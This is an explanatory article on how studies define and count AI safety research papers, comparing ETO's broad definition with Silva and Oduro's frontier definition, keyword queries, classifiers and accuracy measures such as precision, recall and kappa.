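# Defining and classifying AI safety papers with keywords and machine-learning classifiers

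## How are AI safety papers counted?

AI safety is the branch of artificial intelligence research that aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm, whether through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of goals their makers didn't intend. Funders, governments and researchers often want to know how much of this research exists, and they usually measure it by counting papers. This means taking a large collection of publications, identifying the ones about AI safety, and reporting their number or their share of all AI research. A person can classify a few hundred papers, but classifying tens of thousands or millions requires a computer program, and its errors affect the total.

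Interest in these totals comes mostly from arguments about how much effort goes into AI safety. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) put safety at an estimated 1–3% of AI publications and asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) cited a figure of about 2% of papers at top machine learning venues in reply to the view that plenty of researchers already work on the problem. Semafor's article *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* presented a 2% share as a reason to question public and private priorities. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it appears, because both the 1–3% range and Semafor's 2% draw on the Emerging Technology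 Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the figure for top venues describes a different set of papers.

Funders can also use paper counts to look for neglected lines of research within AI safety. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) reasoned that a funder who ignores what companies already do may fund the same work again. They sorted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by approach. Two papers dealt with safety by design, one with "model organisms" (small demonstrations of deception or other bad behaviour, on which researchers can test remedies), and none with the risks of several AI systems interacting. They suggested that these approaches may progress slowly without outside money. They added that companies have reasons to keep some safety research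 unpublished, so they may be working more on an approach than the number of papers suggests.

### Why no ready-made list exists

AI safety papers can't be counted by starting from the main journals or an index category, as papers in a settled discipline often can. ETO points out in *How we define AI safety* that the field has no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading research repositories, and no widely accepted standard for what belongs to it. General classification schemes are little help because they follow traditional academic disciplines, and work on emerging technologies cuts across several of those, as Aiken, Dunham and colleagues explain in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (2024).

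Statistics exist for related categories. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), for instance, counts 992 papers on "responsible AI" at leading AI conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024. But depending on the definition of safety, some responsible AI papers may not be safety papers, and vice versa, so anyone who wants a count of safety papers has to make their own.

### The steps of a count

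A study first needs a corpus, the set of papers it will search or classify. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used the main-track papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, 69,290 of which had usable abstracts. ETO examines the English-language articles about AI in CSET's merged corpus, which combines several databases of scholarly literature and held more than 260 million publications when Aiken and colleagues described it. Later steps cannot recover work that the corpus leaves out, such as blog posts or internal company reports.

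The next step is to define AI safety research. ETO counts research that aims to make AI systems do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, under real-world conditions. This broad definition includes work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias in any AI system. Silva and Oduro use a frontier definition, which covers only work on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. For example, a paper on making a traffic-sign detector resist stickers that fool it would count as safety research under ETO's definition, but would fall into a separate reliability class under Silva and Oduro's rules.

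Researchers then apply the definition to every paper, usually based only on its title and abstract. Three methods are common.

A keyword query classifies a paper as AI safety if its text contains a term from a fixed list. Anyone can read the list and rerun the search, but the search ignores the context in which a term appears. Silva and Oduro note that "alignment" can also mean lining up two images.

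A trained classifier is a statistical model that learns from labelled examples which text patterns indicate a safety paper, then labels new papers. The example labels may come from people or from weak supervision, which uses many imperfect rules instead of human readers, as in the training of the ETO classifier.

A prompted language model receives the definition in ordinary words, along with a paper's title and abstract, and returns a label. It needs no labelled training examples, so its labels depend mostly on how the prompt is worded.

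Some studies combine methods. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) listed 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to screen every paper that matched at least one keyword, and kept 6,442 papers.

Researchers then have to test the labels, usually against hand labels, which are a human reader's decisions on whether each paper meets the definition. At ETO, CSET staff labelled articles by hand over several rounds and revised the definition as they went. Delaney and colleagues did the reverse, using a language model to check how people had sorted the papers, and those people then changed some of their choices.

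Last, the study reports the number of safety papers or their share of all papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Growth can look rather different on the two measures. At the ten conferences Silva and Oduro studied, safety papers rose 38-fold, from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so the share of safety papers rose only about 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%.

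### Measuring a method's mistakes

An invented example will help define the measures of accuracy. A careful reader goes through all 1,000 papers in a corpus and finds that 50 are about AI safety. An automatic method then marks 78 of the same 1,000 papers as safety, including 40 of the reader's 50.

| | Reader: safety | Reader: not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method: safety** | 40 | 38 | 78 |
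| **Method: not safety** | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | True share of safety papers in the corpus or test sample | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Precision | Of the papers that the method marks as safety, the share that the reader also calls safety | 40 / 78 | 51% |
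| Recall | Of the papers that the reader calls safety, the share that the method finds | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.513 × 0.80 / (0.513 + 0.80) | 0.625 |
| False-positive rate | Of the non-safety papers, the share that the method wrongly marks as safety | 38 / 950 | 4% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement between two labellers, corrected for the agreement expected by chance | (0.952 − 0.880) / (1 − 0.880) | 0.60 |

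This method has a false-positive rate of only 4%, but nearly half of the papers it marks as safety are wrongly marked, because safety papers are rare in the sample. Non-safety papers outnumber them 19 to 1, so the 38 wrongly marked papers almost equal the 40 correctly marked ones. In a sample of 500 safety and 500 non-safety papers, the same method, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would correctly mark 400 papers and wrongly mark 20, for a precision of 95%. A precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence of safety papers in the test sample.

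F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because an ordinary average is too high for methods that do well on one and badly on the other. A program that labeled all 1,000 papers as safety papers would have 100% recall and 5% precision. The ordinary average would be 52.5%, while F1 would be below 10%.

Kappa corrects for agreement that would be expected by chance. The method and the reader agree on 952 of the 1,000 papers, or 95.2%, but a program that never marked anything as safety would agree with the reader on 95%. Kappa therefore compares the actual agreement with how often two labellers would agree if each assigned labels at random at their own usual rate. They would both choose "safety" 0.4% of the time (0.078 × 0.05) and both choose "not safety" 87.6% of the time (0.922 × 0.95), for a total of 88%. The method's agreement is 7.2 percentage points above that, out of a possible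 12, so its kappa is 0.60, while the program that marks nothing scores zero.

Silva and Oduro had two language models judge whether safety or ethics was central enough to each candidate paper for it to stay in the study. The models agreed 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. This is because 77% of the candidates passed, and two labellers who pass most papers will often agree by chance (roughly 72% of the time here, working back from the published figures). Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.79, so whether the agreement looks mediocre or good depends partly on the choice of statistic.

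Recall is the hardest of these measures to establish because the missed papers are among the rejected ones, which nobody reads. In the invented example, a checker would have to read about 92 rejected papers to find one safety paper. Omissions are often found in other ways. Delaney and colleagues found that faulty code had dropped relevant papers from the first version of their study. The corrected report has 80 papers, but *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a web page by the report's publisher, IAPS, gives 61, apparently the count before the correction. If so, the first version contained at most 76% of the corrected set. Some papers may still have been missing after the correction. In a comment under Stein-Perlman's link post *IAPS* (2024), Arthur Conmy wrote that the project's data still lacked about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, the area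 he knew.

False positives raise the total number of papers counted, while omissions lower it. For example, a hypothetical method that misses 10 of 50 safety papers and wrongly includes 38 other papers would report a total of 78. A researcher who knows the error rates can use a formula to correct the total.

### What "AI research" means in a share

Calculating the share of papers that are about AI safety also requires a total paper count. This is easy for a set of conferences, since the proceedings list every accepted paper. No such list exists for AI research as a whole, so CSET uses another classifier to identify AI papers.

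Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, built the original version from arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, often before formal publication. Authors on arXiv choose subject tags for their papers, and editors review the tags. Dunham and colleagues treated six subjects as AI: artificial intelligence, language processing, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems and robotics. They trained a model to predict from a title and abstract whether a paper would carry one of those tags, then ran it on publications from outside arXiv. The tags are useful because they follow researchers' own usage as it changes. When a team at the publisher Elsevier had earlier tried to define AI by keywords, outside experts could not agree on a set of terms.

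Dunham and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of six subjects is open to dispute. They left out information retrieval, for example, although 42% of the papers with that as their main subject also carried one of the six AI tags.

Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, tested a newer version of the classifier on about 234,000 arXiv papers and measured 89% precision and 87% recall. This means that about one in nine of the papers it labelled as AI had no AI tag, and it missed about one in eight of the papers that did. Recall was 81% on papers from 13 top AI conferences, and even that figure may be too high because the classifier's training data included many of the same papers. One of the conference papers it missed was a 2011 paper on releasing data without exposing the individuals in it. ETO runs its safety classifier only on articles already classified as AI,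 so a safety paper that the AI classifier misses is left out of both the safety count and the total AI count.

No hand labels exist for the merged corpus as a whole, so Schoeberl and colleagues could not calculate precision or recall for it. Instead, they compared four ways of finding AI research among 72.6 million publications: keywords, a general scheme of research fields, the arXiv classifier, and clusters of papers that cite one another. Each method found between 1.7 million and 2.7 million AI publications. About 5 million publications counted as AI under at least one method, but only about 595,000 did under all four. If the number of safety papers stayed fixed, switching from the largest total to the smallest would raise a 2% share to about 3.1%. In practice, the number of safety papers would probably fall too, since there would be fewer AI articles to search.

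## Do fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability count as AI safety?

The answer depends on the definition used. ETO counts robustness, explainability and most work on unwanted bias as AI safety, but leaves out most work on privacy. Silva and Oduro assign bias and privacy to AI ethics, and put explainability and much of robustness in a separate class for reliability. Neither choice is a mistake, but the resulting totals for AI safety cover different sets of topics.

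Three other studies set different boundaries. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three literature databases for eleven areas they considered part of the field, including AI ethics, AI policy, fairness and privacy. Roytburg and Miller sorted conference papers into safety and ethics, with a mixed group for papers that used the vocabulary of both. The AI Safety Research Tracker, introduced in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), covers the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In the table below, "in" means that a study counts the work as AI safety.

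| Kind of work | ETO | Three-conference tracker | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller | Juric and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | In, except arguments about what fairness means | Out (ethics and fairness class) | Out (ethics), unless the paper treats bias mainly as a frontier-safety problem | Out (ethics) | In |
| Robustness | In | Partly in: adversarial robustness is a safety topic, reliability a separate class | In for large language models and agents, out for narrow vision models | In | In |
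| Privacy | Mostly out | Not among the named classes or topics | Out (ethics), except attacks that extract data from large language models | Out (ethics) | In |
| Explainability | In | Out (reliability class) | Out (reliability, or ethics if the explanation is for affected people) | In, though "transparency" is ethics | In |
| Interpretability of large models | In, as explainability | In | In | In | In, together with explainability |
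| Policy | Mostly out | In | Split between safety and ethics | Mostly out (ethics) | In |
| Research agendas | Out | Not among the named classes or topics | No separate rule | No separate rule, but surveys that add nothing new are out | No separate rule |

The five studies agree on only one row, the interpretability of large models, or working out what happens inside systems such as chatbots. Two of the entries in that row are indirect. ETO names explainability and monitoring, not interpretability, and Juric and colleagues ran one search for explainability and interpretability together, when large language models were a small part of the field.

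The column for Juric and colleagues is the most inclusive because they started from a scheme that divides technical safety into three parts. Specification means defining what a system is for, robustness means withstanding disturbances, and assurance means monitoring, understanding and controlling the system while it runs. They put fairness under specification, and privacy and explainability under assurance. Ethics and policy are two other branches of AI safety, alongside the technical one.

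This scheme includes a lot of ordinary applied machine learning. In Juric and colleagues' data, the journal with the most technical safety articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249, and the articles' keywords included "fuzzy systems" 929 times and "genetic algorithms" 738 times. Practical limits also affected what the scheme covers. Juric and colleagues left out verifiability, for example, because they couldn't write a query that found it cleanly.

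The columns for the three-conference tracker and for Silva and Oduro look alike, but this is weak evidence of a consensus because the two classifications weren't made independently. Their four classes have nearly the same names, and all 17 of the tracker's safety topics are among Silva and Oduro's 19. The other two are third-party auditing and evaluations of harm and trustworthiness.

Studies that use the same topic names may also draw the boundary of AI safety differently. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022. Silva and Oduro, whose ten conferences include the tracker's three, found that interpretability and related work made up more than half of safety papers in 2020. The difference may be partly because the tracker included some papers on attacks against image classifiers that Silva and Oduro's rules treat as reliability research.

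### ETO's definition, phrase by phrase

ETO counts research as AI safety if it aims to make AI systems work properly outside the laboratory, where a system that did well on test data may encounter different data, stricter demands, or inputs designed to mislead it. This applies to any kind of AI system. ETO uses the OECD's description of an AI system, which covers any machine that turns data into predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives.

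ETO counts an article only if it is "focused on" this goal. This means that safety must be the article's main subject, and that the subject must bear directly on how deployed systems behave. A short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article isn't enough.

To illustrate the second condition, ETO says that an article on how to make a system follow utilitarian values, or on how a system might violate them, probably counts. An article arguing that utilitarian ethics is theoretically better than deontological ethics (roughly, that consequences matter more than duties), and that developers should therefore favour it, probably doesn't. An article on a more efficient training method probably doesn't count either, even though accuracy has some bearing on robustness.

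Bias counts as a safety problem under ETO's definition because of the phrase "intended functions". Developers rarely write down everything they intend, so without evidence to the contrary, ETO assumes they don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. The designers of a credit-scoring system presumably don't want it to discriminate illegally by race. If it does, it has failed to perform its intended function, in the same sense as a self-driving car that kills someone.

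ETO also limits "adverse side effects" to those that follow directly from what a deployed system does, so it excludes an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise certain governments.

A list of topics that normally qualify comes next. Apart from robustness, explainability and undesired bias, it includes:

- specifying the goals of AI systems, and aligning systems with human values and intentions;
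- monitoring and controlling AI systems;
- testing systems in the environments where people will use them;
- building a particular, defined idea of fairness or ethics into a system;
- AI systems that can work well with humans or with other agents that aren't AI.

Privacy may be the most surprising exclusion, since a model that reveals someone's medical records has had an adverse side effect. ETO places privacy under the responsible production of inputs, next to the treatment of annotated data. Work on inputs counts only to the extent that it directly affects how the deployed system performs or what harm it does. ETO says most privacy-preserving machine learning fails this test.

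ETO's definition of AI safety usually excludes public policy because it tends to target other people's incentives to build safer systems rather than how to build or deploy them. A paper on liability law, for example, probably wouldn't qualify. But the definition includes interventions in a system's surroundings, such as user training and governance measures, if they may affect the system's performance or side effects, so a paper on how a hospital should supervise its diagnostic software could qualify.

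ETO's rule also excludes research agendas, polls of researchers and bibliometric studies (statistical studies of publications). Oddly, this would ordinarily exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that Roytburg and Miller credit with defining a technical research agenda for the field. It would also exclude every counting study in the table.

Articles are less likely to meet the definition if they rely on better benchmark scores to show their value or if their main contribution is to reframe a problem. ETO tells its readers to assume that an article doesn't meet the definition if its argument or its relevance to AI is unclear. The definition therefore covers a broad range of topics but has fairly strict requirements for how an article addresses them.

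### Silva and Oduro's four classes

ETO asks a yes-or-no question about each article, so a study of biased hiring software can be safety research and ethics research at once. Silva and Oduro instead give each paper exactly one class, according to its main focus:

- **AI ethics** covers harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, and decisions for which nobody is accountable.
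- **AI safety** covers understanding, aligning or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk.
- **Reliability and explainable AI** covers robustness, uncertainty and explanations for narrow or already deployed models.
- **General machine learning** covers everything else, including work on performance and efficiency.

To stay in the study, a paper also has to treat safety or ethics as at least as important as its other goals, so a passing remark about risk isn't enough here either.

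The classes overlap in ordinary usage, so Silva and Oduro wrote rules for the most common cases. They classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics, unless the paper studies bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models, for example through harmlessness benchmarks, guardrails or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Privacy-preserving learning counts as ethics, but attacks that extract training data from large language models count as safety. Adversarial robustness counts as reliability if the target is a narrow vision model, and as safety if it is a large language model or an agent.

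Researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely and sometimes interchangeably, so classifying these papers requires a finer distinction. Silva and Oduro classify a paper as safety if it offers general insight into how models represent information or reason, even if its experiments used a toy model. They put explanations aimed at the people affected by a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant, under ethics, and methods that explain the outputs of narrow or deployed models after the fact under reliability. Their rule for interpretability is broader than their rule for robustness, under which general insight doesn't qualify a paper on a small model as safety.

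Policy papers are divided between the safety and ethics classes. Within safety, 21 papers had policy and governance as their primary topic, while the "governance and law" group within ethics had 183. Searching only the safety class would miss most of the AI policy research these conferences publish.

### Three borderline papers

Three invented papers show how ETO's rules and Silva and Oduro's work in practice.

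The first paper describes a new adversarial attack that changes a few pixels to make an image classifier mistake a panda for a bus. Like the traffic-sign paper described earlier, it counts as safety research for ETO and reliability research for Silva and Oduro. If the attack had used the same altered image against an AI agent that reads web pages from screenshots, Silva and Oduro would probably count the paper as safety research too. Their boundary depends more on the system under attack than on the technique, and it will get harder to apply as more language models also process images.

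The second paper proposes a better method of differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise during training so that the finished model reveals very little about whether any one person's records were in the data. ETO would ordinarily exclude the paper as privacy-preserving machine learning, and Silva and Oduro would call it ethics, so neither would count it as safety research. But Silva and Oduro do count a paper that recovers people's records from a large language model, which means their definition puts demonstrating a privacy leak and preventing it in different categories.

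The third paper measures whether a language model associates certain jobs with men. ETO would count it as AI safety because this is undesired bias in an AI system. Silva and Oduro would normally put it under ethics. But if the same measurements had been described as part of a harmlessness benchmark for frontier models, the exception for frontier-safety problems would apply, and the paper could move to safety. Framing can change the category because the classification uses only the title and abstract.

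Similar disagreements arise with real papers. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified with papers in their own collection. They gave the same label to 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but to only 27% of the 1,882 called safety. They classified most of the remaining 73% as reliability or general machine learning. So the two studies mostly agree on what ethics includes but often disagree about robustness and related topics.

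### Arguments for a broad definition

ETO says it defines AI safety broadly because its figures serve many kinds of reader and it wanted to capture a wide variety of plausible ideas of AI safety. It acknowledges that readers who care mostly about one type of bias, or about the long-term dangers of more advanced systems, may find that the figures cover a different body of research from the one they have in mind.

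In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to the view that AI safety is mainly a project of reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. They argue that this view may exclude researchers who care about safety but approach it differently, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who don't believe the predictions of existential risk.

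Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh systematically reviewed the literature to find out what safety researchers had worked on. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers containing a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. They also followed citations from 11 influential papers. This gave them 2,783 candidates, which they reduced to 383 by reading. A paper had to focus on AI, state a clear need for safe AI as part of its motivation, and offer something useful beyond one narrow application.

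Terms that appeared together in titles and abstracts formed four clusters, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh connect each with an older safety tradition. Papers on people, health and society share the aims of safety work in aviation and medicine. Papers on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error under constraints, resemble control theory and systems engineering. Work on keeping classifiers accurate despite noisy data resembles reliability engineering, and work on adversarial attacks resembles cybersecurity. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of technological safety, and that a definition built around existential risk leaves out much of its history.

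Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review makes it hard to claim that AI safety began with, or consists only of, concern about superintelligent machines. It is less decisive about where the field's boundary should go. They used "robust" as a search term for safety, so they were bound to find that robustness is a large part of the literature, although requiring papers to have a safety motivation would have removed some irrelevant ones. Their largest risk category, noise and outliers, includes problems such as learning from wrongly labelled data. Whether solving such a problem is safety research arguably depends on what happens when the classifier fails, even if the engineering methods are the same.

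Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished their search on 1 November 2023 and mostly left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the work on advanced AI first appears, as they acknowledge. At the ten conferences Silva and Oduro studied, the number of frontier-safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, so a review from late 2023 would understate the share of the field that frontier research has since become. The three drawbacks are also claims about how researchers and the public react, which a review of technical papers can't test.

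### Arguments for a narrow definition

Silva and Oduro put reliability in its own class to avoid counting general improvements in machine learning as safety progress. They cite a 2024 paper on "safetywashing" in which Ren and colleagues ask whether AI safety benchmarks measure safety progress. The concern is reasonable because almost any improvement makes a system fail less often, and a definition that covered all such improvements would classify much of machine learning as safety research.

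ETO partly shares this concern, so it excludes general gains in accuracy and is wary of articles that rely on benchmark scores. The two definitions differ on borderline work, such as a method that helps an image classifier handle blurred photographs. ETO would normally count this as robustness to corrupted inputs, even if the classifier's failures would harm nobody.

A narrow count also suits some questions better. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues relied on ETO's broad count when they argued that too little research addresses extreme risks. The share of research on extreme risks was probably lower, so a narrower count would have strengthened their argument. A broad count is better for studying whether companies test their products adequately before release, because a frontier definition leaves out most of the relevant work.

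Keeping the classes separate is useful whichever definition one prefers. Silva and Oduro point out that readers who want a broader count can add the reliability class to safety. Readers can't narrow ETO's count, because its single safety label doesn't distinguish articles about frontier systems from those about traffic signs or credit scores.

But the frontier definition also has a weakness, because it depends on when it was written. Silva and Oduro took it from the safety policies of leading AI companies and recent research agendas, and they warn that standards in this area are changing quickly. They applied it to papers going back to 2020, when far weaker systems counted as highly capable. If companies revise their lists of dangers, a future study that follows the same principle could classify the same papers differently.

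Even a class limited to frontier safety may be too broad for readers interested only in catastrophic risks. The three-conference tracker acknowledges that it can include papers on narrow topics only vaguely relevant to realistic risks. A score for relevance to existential risk was considered, but language models judged it poorly and human judgements could contradict one another. The tracker also calls the boundary between frontier safety and neighbouring subjects "inherently fuzzy".

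### The charge that frontier safety leaves out harms to Black communities

Silva and Oduro adopted the frontier definition to criticise it. They begin with the frameworks in which AI developers list the dangers that would lead them to add safeguards. These dangers are mostly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most of the frameworks do not list racial discrimination, although NVIDIA's includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and Cohere's includes discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

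Such frameworks influence which evaluations companies build, and those evaluations influence which research gets funded and published. Silva and Oduro conclude that the definition of safety helps determine whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he represented all of humanity.

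The papers Silva and Oduro examined fit this account. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in the title or abstract, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. None named Black or African-diaspora communities. But Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their rules assign most research on social bias to ethics, so the finding that race research counts as ethics is "partly true by construction". They therefore base the argument on three measures they describe as independent of the class label: how often safety papers deal with race, what words abstracts use for racial harms, and where race-focused papers appear.

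The first of these measures is less independent than it appears. The rules that assign bias papers to ethics also determine which papers remain in the safety class, so they partly account for a low number there. One part of the result is harder to attribute to those rules. The safety class has a topic for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness that explicitly includes biased and unfair outputs, yet race was a central or substantial subject in none of its 91 papers.

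The abstracts' vocabulary is better evidence. A language model separately recorded whether each abstract described the racial harm in the language of safety, ethics, both or neither. Of 254 race-focused papers, 245 used only ethics language, three used safety language with or without ethics language, and six used neither.

Some of the 245 papers found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. A safety measure that harms the people it is supposed to protect would seem to be a safety problem under almost any definition, but the researchers described it as a bias problem. Silva and Oduro coded race only in papers already classed as ethics or safety, so they would have missed any such work in the reliability class.

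The venue figures don't depend on the vocabulary or class labels, apart from that same restriction. Three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254 race-focused papers, although they account for 2.5% of all papers in the study. The four machine learning conferences, which account for 76.5% of all papers, published 30 of the race-focused ones. This is weaker evidence about how safety is defined, because machine learning conferences could publish little about race for reasons unrelated to what anyone calls safety.

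The evidence supports the claim that published safety research rarely discusses racial harm, but gives weaker support to the claim that the definition is responsible. Silva and Oduro have a good reply to anyone who defends the exclusion by saying that safety is about catastrophes. Only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers are about control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biorisk. Most are about interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training, which can concern everyday harms as easily as disasters.

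Under a broad definition such as ETO's, many of the 254 papers would count as safety research, and the statistics would no longer show race as nearly absent from the field, although the research itself would be unchanged. Silva and Oduro don't ask for this. They say their question isn't whether race "really" belongs to safety, and they warn against using their findings to absorb race research into safety on safety's existing terms.

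### Safety and ethics as separate fields

The dispute over definitions stems from a longer disagreement between two groups of researchers. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", common among ethics researchers, that attention to unlikely but enormous future risks takes money and talent away from people whom AI systems are harming now. The opposing "scoping argument" is that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for engineers to act on. Researchers on both sides have a reason to care how a paper is labelled, because labels affect which field appears to be growing or short of money.

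The division is partly social. Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one group. But 51% of authors with at least two papers had keywords from both the safety and the ethics lists in their work. People seem to cross the boundary in subject matter more often than the collaboration figure might suggest.

Conference categories don't settle the matter neutrally either. Roytburg and Miller observe that calls for papers still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Even the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two together, does this.

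In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who earlier wrote *AI Safety for Everyone*, distinguish four positions the two fields can take toward each other. In radical confrontation, one side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, researchers ignore the other side's ideas. In compartmentalized coexistence, they work alongside each other and may mention the other field's concerns, but don't discuss the disagreements. In critical bridging, they identify the disagreements openly while working together on shared problems.

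A language model scored 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers from 1 to 4 on how seriously they dealt with the other field's positions and on how far they combined ideas from both fields. Papers with low scores on both scales were classified as disengagement and made up 95.4% of the total. Of the rest, 72 were classified as coexistence, 59 as bridging and 32 as confrontation. Confrontation was more common among ethics papers (1.5%) than among safety papers (0.3%). Some ethics papers argued, for instance, that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack.

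The 95.4% figure needs careful reading. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a paper on the inner workings of a language model gets the same label just because it doesn't mention fairness. The scores are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, Cohen's kappa was 0.48 for the first scale and 0.38 for the second. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after they had read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

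For anyone writing a definition, the comparison of topics is more useful than the headline figure, because both fields work on all four of the disputed subjects:

- **Explainability:** Ethics researchers study whether people can understand and act on an explanation of an automated decision, while safety researchers mostly try to understand, monitor and control a model's behaviour from the inside.
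- **Robustness:** When the data change after training, safety researchers look for a loss of performance, and ethics researchers ask whether the system remains fair.
- **Privacy:** Both fields work on differential privacy and on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model.
- **Fairness:** Ethics has most of the methods for measuring and reducing unfair outcomes. Papers that engage with the other field often mention discrimination as a risk, but seem less likely to offer such methods themselves.

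A list of topics alone therefore can't separate safety from ethics. The definition also has to specify a paper's purpose or the kind of system it studies, as Silva and Oduro's rules for borderline papers do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead counted everything published at two ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, as ethics. That method is simple and easy to repeat, but Silva and Oduro found 63 safety papers at AIES, FAccT and a third ethics conference.

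The fields intersect most directly in work on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. Around a third of the bridging and confrontation papers dealt with moral reasoning, and a similar share dealt with methods for teaching a system what people prefer. Each subject appeared in about a tenth of the disengaged papers. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, bridging papers apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should adopt, while confrontation papers express doubt that conflicting values can be combined into one target.

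In this area, ETO counts a paper on how to build a chosen set of values into a system as safety, but not a paper on which values to choose. Technical robustness hardly features where the fields meet. It appeared in about 20% of the disengaged papers but in none of the 91 that bridged or confronted. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend more work on shared problems, but they don't propose merging the fields, and they accept that some disagreements reflect legitimate differences in values that should remain.

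## What do keyword searches find and miss?

A keyword search can return papers that use its terms in an unrelated sense and miss relevant papers that use other terms. Revising the query to reduce one kind of error often increases the other.

### Building and tuning a query

Databases of scholarly literature let users join words and phrases with AND and OR. Every AND adds a condition that a paper must meet, every OR adds another way to meet a condition, and quotation marks ask for an exact phrase. Juric and colleagues printed all 13 of the queries behind their survey, including these three:

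| Topic | Query |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | `"adversarial examples"` |
| Explainability | `("artificial intelligence" OR "machine learning" OR "AI") AND "explainable"` |
| Value alignment | `("value alignment" OR "alignment problem") AND "artificial" AND "ethics"` |

They developed the queries in Scopus, the most flexible of their three databases. They ran a query, looked at a sample of the results, and revised the wording until about 90% of the results were on topic. They call this figure "purity", which is precision estimated from a sample. They then ran the finished queries in Web of Science and Google Scholar, where precision may have differed.

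Some queries are much stricter than others. A paper counts towards adversarial robustness if the phrase "adversarial examples" appears in any field that the database searches. To count towards value alignment, a paper needs one of two phrases as well as the words "artificial" and "ethics". A technical paper on how a robot can learn what people want might discuss value alignment at length without mentioning ethics, so the query would miss it. The fairness query also requires "ethics", and the query for corrigibility (roughly, whether a system lets people correct it) requires "risk".

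The extra conditions are presumably needed because the main terms are ambiguous. An "alignment problem" could also concern DNA sequences or translated sentences, whereas "adversarial examples" has one common meaning in computer science. Topics with less distinctive names therefore need stricter queries, which miss more papers. Juric and colleagues found far fewer papers on value alignment than on the largest topics. There probably are fewer, but the queries would have exaggerated the difference.

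Smaller choices of search terms also affect the results. The explainability query accepts "machine learning" in place of "artificial intelligence", but the interpretability query doesn't. A paper on interpretable machine learning that never mentions artificial intelligence would match neither query unless it also used the word "explainable". The AI ethics query includes "friendly AI" and "existential risk" combined with "AI", so papers about human extinction counted as ethics, though most of them would be safety papers under Silva and Oduro's definition.

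### Why 90% purity says nothing about recall

Suppose a database holds 1,000 papers on value alignment. A researcher's first query returns 2,000 papers, of which 800 are relevant, so precision is 40% and recall is 80%. The researcher then adds the condition AND "ethics", and the query returns 300 papers, of which 270 are relevant. Precision reaches the 90% target, but recall falls to 27%. Reading a sample of the 300 results wouldn't reveal the low recall, because the 730 missed papers aren't among them. If the researcher counted results to estimate the number of papers on value alignment, the first query would give twice the true number and the second less than a third of it.

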